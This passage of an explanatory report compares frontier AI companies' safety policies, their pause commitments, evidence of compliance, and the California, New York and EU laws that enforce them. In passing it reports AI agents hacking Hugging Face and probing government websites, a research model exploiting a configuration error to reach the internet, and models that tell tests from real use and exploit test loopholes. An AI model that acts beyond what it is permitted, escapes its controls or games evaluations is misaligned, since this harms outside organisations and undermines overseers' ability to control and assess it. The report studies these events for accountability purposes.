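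Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which rivals would publish similar policies and try to improve on them. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". That fits OpenAI, which published its first version in December 2023. But Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before an AI summit in Seoul, so the summit may have influenced it more than Anthropic's example did.

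At the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Only three already had a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The deadline seems to have helped, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, but a company that missed it faced no penalty.

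Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. The latest full count appears to be METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists twelve published policies as of December 2025, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

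The number may have grown since then, because California has required large developers to publish a policy since January 2026. But Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no full published policy in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group.

The text spread partly because the companies read each other's policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes in footnotes that two of OpenAI's internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI. This looks like the professional pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described. METR also offers example drafts, according to its *Published company policies*. They resemble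 the NAIC's model acts, except that METR presents them as illustrations and doesn't recommend that anyone adopt them.

### What the policies have in common

OpenAI's policy, for example, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which describe the abilities a model would need to create a serious risk.

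Before OpenAI releases a model, its staff run automated tests, with scores chosen in advance as warning signs. They test a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available, because an attacker might get past the refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff must write a second report on whether the safeguards are good enough. The panel then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

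There are two kinds of safeguards. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, limit what users can get from a model. Security measures protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the deployment safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation.

METR checked which of these parts each of the twelve policies contained in December 2025.

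| Part of the policy | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full capability | 7 |

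All twelve companies promised oversight and updates, but four (Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI) set no conditions for halting development. The policies also address different dangers. Cohere's covers malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than catastrophes. METR lists it because Cohere published it as its frontier policy.

### One threshold, different duties

Most of the policies cover help with chemical or biological weapons. The table compares the main threshold in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies with the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

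| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "low to medium resourced actors" |
| What the help leads to | They can make or obtain weapons, and deploy them, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | They can create "known biological or chemical threats" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
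| Compared with | No stated baseline | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| What the company must do | Keep its protections at least as strong as they are now | Apply strong security, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | Approve the remaining risk before outside release, and apply a recommended level of security or one it judges adequate |

Suppose a model can help a chemistry graduate make a known nerve agent but not spread it. The model has probably crossed OpenAI's threshold but may not have crossed Anthropic's, which also mentions deploying the weapon. Under Google DeepMind's policy, staff would have to estimate whether the model makes large-scale harm more likely, which depends on how many people might try and how often they would succeed. Careful teams applying these three policies could reach three different answers from the same test results.

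The duties differ more at the next level up, where a model could help experts develop new weapons. OpenAI calls this level "Critical" and promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. Google DeepMind has no higher threshold for these weapons. So a model that could stand in for a world-leading weapons specialist would require OpenAI to halt development, but not necessarily the other two. But OpenAI decides when its halt ends, because it writes the standard that the safeguards must meet.

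The policies also differ in which weapons they cover. Google DeepMind's policy covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's thresholds covered all four in 2025, but the current ones name only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics in 2025, partly because it can't study them fully without classified information.

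### Grading the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of several groups' attempts to grade the policies. It scores the twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, it gives a score, a quotation from the policy, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

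Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying each other more.

These scores assess only documents, so a company could score well and ignore its policy, or score badly and be very careful. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They also took their scoring criteria from an earlier paper that some of them wrote. Aviation had decades of accidents to learn from, so a low score for a young industry is less damning than it sounds.

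The policies were weakest on finding dangers that nobody has listed in advance, and most companies scored near zero there. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable definitions. Most companies described research plans rather than safeguards for a model that escapes its developers' control.

The gap between best practice and the median was largest in governance, at 75% against 20%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. This is harder to excuse than the technical gaps because AI companies could hire risk officers and auditors, as banks have for decades, without a scientific breakthrough.

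The Future of Life Institute's panel of seven experts used letter grades instead. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C− and xAI's a D. Z.ai and the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud had not published full policies, but each got a D−, one notch below xAI, largely because of China's regulations. Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek each got an F.

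### Promises to pause

Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Many of the changes are technical, but the promises to stop have become noticeably weaker.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this commitment with two lists: what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone.

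Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures but its own fall short of theirs. It makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, when a pause would arguably hurt it most. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. Its tests often didn't make clear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the higher standards by itself. For example, RAND describes its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies could take the lead. This is a serious argument against stopping development, but a weaker one against safeguards on a released model. A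 filter that stops Claude from helping to make a weapon is useful whatever other companies do, and Anthropic promises to keep its filters.

In April 2025, OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. But it must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

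Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, and that experts were split over the revision. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so dropping it was a smaller change than it might seem. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but thought the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

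Google DeepMind also lets its staff consider other companies' models. If a similar model is already public with few safeguards, they may conclude that releasing Google's adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not promise to tell the public when it relies on this reasoning. The Future of Life Institute counts Meta as a fourth company that has weakened or dropped a promise to pause.

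### Where the policies tightened

Companies have also added risks and safeguards to their policies. In April 2026 Google DeepMind introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), so that some checks begin before a model becomes severely dangerous. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also recommends stronger security for models that people could misuse, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

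Anthropic had moved in the opposite direction on insiders. In May 2025, the month it first put its main security standard into effect, it excluded them from the threats the standard has to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. The argument is plausible, but excluding insiders also made the standard easier to meet, because they are one of the harder threats to defend against.

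Anthropic now promises more reporting than it did before. It plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This yearly check comes closer to an examination than anything in the NAIC's AI bulletin, though Anthropic chooses and pays the reviewer.

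One company can drop a risk from its policy while another adds it, as happened with persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Five months later, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its policy, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed tests for it, including studies with human participants.

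In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), for Californian and European law. This one does cover harmful manipulation, and it states that its definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the first document's. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. An outsider who wants to know what either company has promised therefore has to read two documents and work out which one applies.

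After a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend its policy (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). In September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the policy by early December.

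### China's template

Chinese developers have signed pledges, but few have published policies of this kind. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Safety Commitments, which 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also calls for stronger assessment of how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields".

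Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a much more detailed text the same month. Under their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a model that approaches a "yellow line" needs more protection and oversight before work continues. Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on the model's development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", for which the framework recommends specific tests. The framework is more of a template than Anthropic's policy, because it was written for other developers to adopt. But a year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai had not published full policies.

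Chinese companies without a frontier safety policy may still test for these dangers. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. China also requires many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch. A recommended national standard for such services lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. A Chinese company may therefore face an official check that an American one does not, but it mainly covers other risks. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and to require frontier safety policies.

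### Strictest, loosest or somewhere between?

The median score was 18%, far below the 54% that a company could reach by copying the best of its peers, so the companies have not converged on the strictest version. They have not all dropped to the level of the weakest policy either. The largest developers have settled on a common structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards, and they still add risks that appear in a rival's policy or in a law.

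The companies are moving towards looser commitments on pausing, in which each company's duties depend partly on what the others do. Their thresholds are steadier, because OpenAI measures dangerous help against the tools of 2021 and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. A model therefore doesn't count as "safe" merely because its rivals are equally dangerous. But both companies allow a rival's weak safeguards to influence how much protection their own model needs.

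Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose one company releases a dangerous model with poor filters. A second company then relaxes its own filters but keeps them slightly stricter than the first's, as OpenAI's policy would allow if the overall risk did not meaningfully rise. A third can then cite both weakly protected models when it judges how much risk its own would add. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, and all three companies could say they had followed their policies. Insurance law, by contrast, doesn't let an insurer charge unfairly discriminatory rates because a competitor already does.

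The companies may be right that one of them can't make the world safe by stopping alone. That is a good reason to want a rule that binds them all, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind say some measures will work only if the whole industry adopts them. Until such a rule exists, OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is one of the firmest left in these policies. One of its models has now reached that level, and the next revision of its policy will show whether OpenAI keeps the promise.

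## Do AI companies do what their safety policies say?

OpenAI stopped part of its work on that model, Astra, in the summer of 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it stopped as much as its policy required. The company wrote the policy, ran the tests and judged the results, and it chooses what to publish. Other developers do much the same. An insurer also supplies the records for its own examination, but an examiner picks the files and a public official adopts the report.

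The wording of the policies makes compliance harder to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final say. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing. The researchers suggest that the current policies are more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

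Even a company that runs every promised test can miss a dangerous ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore follow its policy fully and still release a model the policy was meant to stop.

### What outsiders can see

The most detailed evidence usually comes from system cards, in which companies describe how they tested a new model and which safeguards they added. A company is unlikely to invent a result, since its employees would know and a court or regulator might later ask for the records, but it decides which tests to describe and how fully. Company documents are most convincing when they include facts that reflect badly on the company. For example, when Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests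 three days late.

Incidents show how safeguards perform outside planned tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These disclosures are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that searches its logs more thoroughly will find more incidents.

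Outsiders occasionally find an incident themselves. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article was published.

Outside evaluators are more independent than a company's own staff, but they see only what the company lets them see. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, and had not verified the company's repairs when Reuters reported on their review in October. In November OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its first "embedded" assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These matter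 because an evaluator that needs a company's invitation may fear losing access if it is too critical.

Missed deadlines are easier to judge because anyone can compare the promised date with the actual one. But the deadlines are mostly for publication, and a company that tested carelessly can still publish its report on time.

Former employees may know what a company hasn't disclosed, though some may have a grievance and most saw only part of the work. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), they argued that its planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners on safety. Their prediction doesn't establish that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

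### The White House commitments

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises is about eight earlier voluntary commitments, which fifteen companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple joined in July 2024. Like frontier safety policies, the commitments cover testing, security and reporting, but they also cover other topics, for example labelling AI-generated images.

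*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on those commitments. The researchers looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreement. The two agreed on 76% of the scores, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the scoring involved a fair amount of judgement. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as one to protect children.

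The average company scored 53%, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

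| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

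Wang and colleagues give two averages for the security of model weights, which differ only because they score Palantir, a data analysis company, as zero in one place and 100% in another. Model weight security has the lowest average either way. Very few companies showed that they had a programme for detecting insider threats, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

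These scores measure public disclosure, so a company may score low because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and companies have good reasons to keep some security arrangements private. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low score on rewards for reporting flaws, because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

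The scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no audio or images still received credit for labelling them, which raised the average for that commitment. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but doing so also helps them sell the models.

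### When companies switched safeguards on

Several companies acted on their published promises in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May with Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model had crossed the company's threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer.

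These are some of the clearest cases of companies acting as their policies required. The safeguards had a drawback, since filters against weapons research sometimes block a biologist's harmless question, and both companies could have used the uncertain results as an excuse to wait. But neither had to give up a release. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg Government that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk and was setting up an advisory group of cyber defenders.

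OpenAI has also restricted a model after its tests failed to predict a problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured. It restored access in limited form after adding tests and monitoring. The decision suggests that OpenAI was watching the model and willing to act. The case is also a warning about any policy that relies on tests before release, because the tests OpenAI had in place missed these failures.

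### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to make more disruptive decisions. It immediately paused work in its research clusters in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

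It is unclear whether this amounted to the halt that OpenAI's policy requires at the Critical level. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August, but some training and testing continued under the company's strictest security rules. Continuing that work is consistent with the policy if the safeguards met OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

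Later that month, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In August the company had described new controls meant to prevent any single compromised workload or service from opening a route to the internet. The incident shows that a gap remained while some of the work went on, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its policy, because the company had only started putting its new requirements in place.

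This time OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

The public learned about the halt several days after it began. On 26 September, Condon reported that it followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. A month later, Reuters gave the research model's internet access as the reason. Both problems may have contributed, but reporters depended on OpenAI to tell them when the halt started and why.

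Outside evidence partly confirms that OpenAI used the time to test its defences. Its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, and Brotli's maintainers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. This is better evidence than a statement that the company takes safety seriously, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's own systems are now secure.

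OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, the day before its annual conference for software developers. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

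The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear companies use. At the time, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 18 November it had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

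In a safety case, staff write down why they think a training run is safe before they know how it will turn out. If something goes wrong, an investigator can see which assumption failed. But OpenAI both writes and approves its safety cases, so an outsider would learn more from one rejected case than from any number of accepted ones.

The technology researcher Gina Neff called the August pause "safety by press release", and the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed it but wanted follow-through, according to tbreak. The September halt and the delayed release provide some of that follow-through because both were real interruptions, although the halt lasted only 11 days.

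### Late and missing reports

Companies have also released models before publishing the expected safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, a document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised reports for significant new public releases. It treated this release as experimental, but the public was already using the model.

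OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This may well have been a reasonable judgement about the risk, but it also shows how a company can avoid a reporting duty by deciding that the duty doesn't apply.

At xAI, both the policy and a safety report were late. In February 2025 the company published a draft policy and said it would release a revised version within three months, but it didn't do so until August. In the meantime it released Grok 4, and it published the model card, which is the safety report, about six weeks after the launch. A late report is less useful because customers and outside researchers can't use it to raise objections before people start using the model.

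It is harder to establish whether companies have cut testing short. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could be true of tests that a computer can repeat thousands of times overnight, but not of laboratory studies or the work of experts who need time to think of new ways to misuse a model. A list of any tests that OpenAI dropped or shortened would be better evidence than the number of days.

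### Smaller companies with the same headings

A company can copy the headings of a frontier safety policy without hiring a biologist or a security specialist. There appears to be no public, industry-wide count of evaluation staff, so companies' published accounts of their testing are the best available substitute. The table uses scores from Wang and colleagues for four large developers and four smaller companies. "No" means the researchers found no adequate public evidence by the end of 2024.

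| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | Published safety evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No |
| Scale AI | No | Yes | No |
| Stability AI | No | Yes | No |

Three of the four smaller companies had outsiders test their models, so a company without its own testers can still find dangerous behaviour. But outside testers usually work for a limited time, while staff can test a model throughout its development. The companies also sell different things. Scale AI mainly supplies data and testing services, so Wang and colleagues may have marked it down for lacking safeguards it didn't need.

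Size doesn't explain the whole difference. Microsoft and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, but neither got credit for publishing safety evaluations, although both showed that they did internal red-teaming. xAI could also afford a safety team, yet it published late.

The evidence on responsibility is similarly mixed. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive in charge of risk. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft mentioned a related role without explaining it. A brief mention may be enough at a small company where the person responsible talks to the engineers every day, but an outsider still can't tell whether that person has ever delayed a model.

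Smaller companies face a cost disadvantage. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That expense falls when a company runs fewer models, but the salaries of people who can judge a weapons test don't fall in the same way, because a company needs the same expertise whether it tests two models a year or twenty. A smaller developer may have no unusually dangerous models, but it needs some of that expertise to find out.

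### Do the policies change decisions?

The main evidence that policies change decisions is the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI applied in 2025. Both companies had decided in advance what to do if a model might help someone make a biological weapon, and they acted before anyone had proved the danger. OpenAI also required extra monitoring for Astra once it judged that the model might be Critical. A threshold written in advance probably makes it easier for a safety team to win an argument with colleagues who want to release a model quickly.

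Other evidence suggests that companies mainly promise what they would do anyway. Amazon and Meta were already testing their models internally and publishing safety evaluations by the end of 2024, shortly before they published their frontier policies. In the White House study, the companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signers' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores are weak evidence that signing changed their behavior.

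It is also unclear whether OpenAI's policy caused its two pauses. Both followed serious incidents, at a time when lawmakers and experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, so the company might have paused without a policy. Its plan to extend the policy also suggests the existing text was too narrow for the problems it was finding. But the policy had given OpenAI a safety panel and an agreed way to assess cyber risk before the crisis began, which may have helped it act faster.

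The policies seem to have influenced which safeguards the largest developers add when they release a model. There is much less evidence that a policy alone has made a company stop training, or that smaller companies have changed what they do. The best test would be a costly decision that a company made because of its policy, without a legal requirement or an embarrassing incident to prompt it. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 come fairly close, though that month the company also narrowed the security standard it had to meet.

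The absence of a pause is even harder to interpret. Anthropic says its guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may be right, but outsiders would also see no pause if it had found such behaviour and decided to carry on.

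## Who can enforce frontier safety policies now that laws require them?

An outsider would need the right to demand Anthropic's records to tell those two cases apart. California's attorney general and the European Commission now have versions of that right, and New York will have an oversight office from January 2027. All three act under laws that turn the companies' voluntary policies into legal duties.

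### How a voluntary policy became a legal duty

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to pay for yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). SB 53 mostly requires what the largest developers were already doing. They must publish a safety policy, which the law calls a framework, and a report on each new model.

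Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and let developers keep their risk assessments of internally used models out of public view.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban and closely follows California's text. Insurance regulators had made a similar compromise when they left proxy discrimination out of the AI bulletin to get it adopted.

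The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do so. Companies that sign the code promise to write a framework with risk levels, tests and safeguards, much like the policies they already had. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

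All three laws use the amount of computing in a model's training, measured in arithmetic operations, to decide which developers they cover.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
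| What they publish | Framework, and a report on each new model | Framework, and a report on each new model | Little; under the code, the framework and model reports go to the AI Office |
| When they report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
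| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| When duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

The EU can fine a large developer far more than California can. For a developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, while California can seek up to $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of turnover. Even for the smallest company that must publish a framework in California, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue per violation. New York's cybersecurity fine against Order Express was at least 3.3% of the company's revenue. California could multiply its penalty by proving several violations, but it would need a great many for the total to matter to a company with $20 billion in turnover.

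### Publishing a policy, following it and having a good one

Suppose a company's framework promises to test each new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to "consider" the results before release. The company would break a duty to publish the framework if it never did so, and a duty to follow the framework if it published it but skipped the tests. But if it publishes the framework, runs the tests, learns that the model can break into banks, considers this and releases the model anyway, it breaks neither duty. It would be in violation only if the law also required its policy to be adequate.

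In California, a large developer faces a penalty if it fails to publish the required documents, makes a prohibited false statement or "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The framework must cover subjects including thresholds, safeguards, security and internal oversight, but the law sets no minimum for how safe a model must be. New York's amended act works in much the same way.

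The EU comes closest to imposing the third duty. Providers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can argue that a company followed its framework and still did too little. That gives the Commission a stronger case against a weak policy, but the Commission needs staff who can say what an adequate safeguard would have been. California's lawyers mainly have to compare what a company wrote with what it did.

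Even this comparison can be difficult. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's policy therefore called for safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it had not applied. OpenAI replied that the policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous, Fortune reported. Courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. It is unclear whether they would read an ambiguous safety policy against its developer.

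A duty to follow one's own policy also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under California's SB 53, a developer may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, the month after the law took effect, Anthropic replaced its broad commitment to pause. The timing doesn't show that the law caused the change, since Anthropic gave other reasons and had been revising the policy for years, but company lawyers now have reason to ask whether a firm promise is worth the legal risk.

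OpenAI and Anthropic keep their compliance frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. The attorney general may therefore have trouble enforcing a promise to stop training that appears only in a voluntary policy, but could still argue that the company misled the public about what it would do.

### What counts as an incident?

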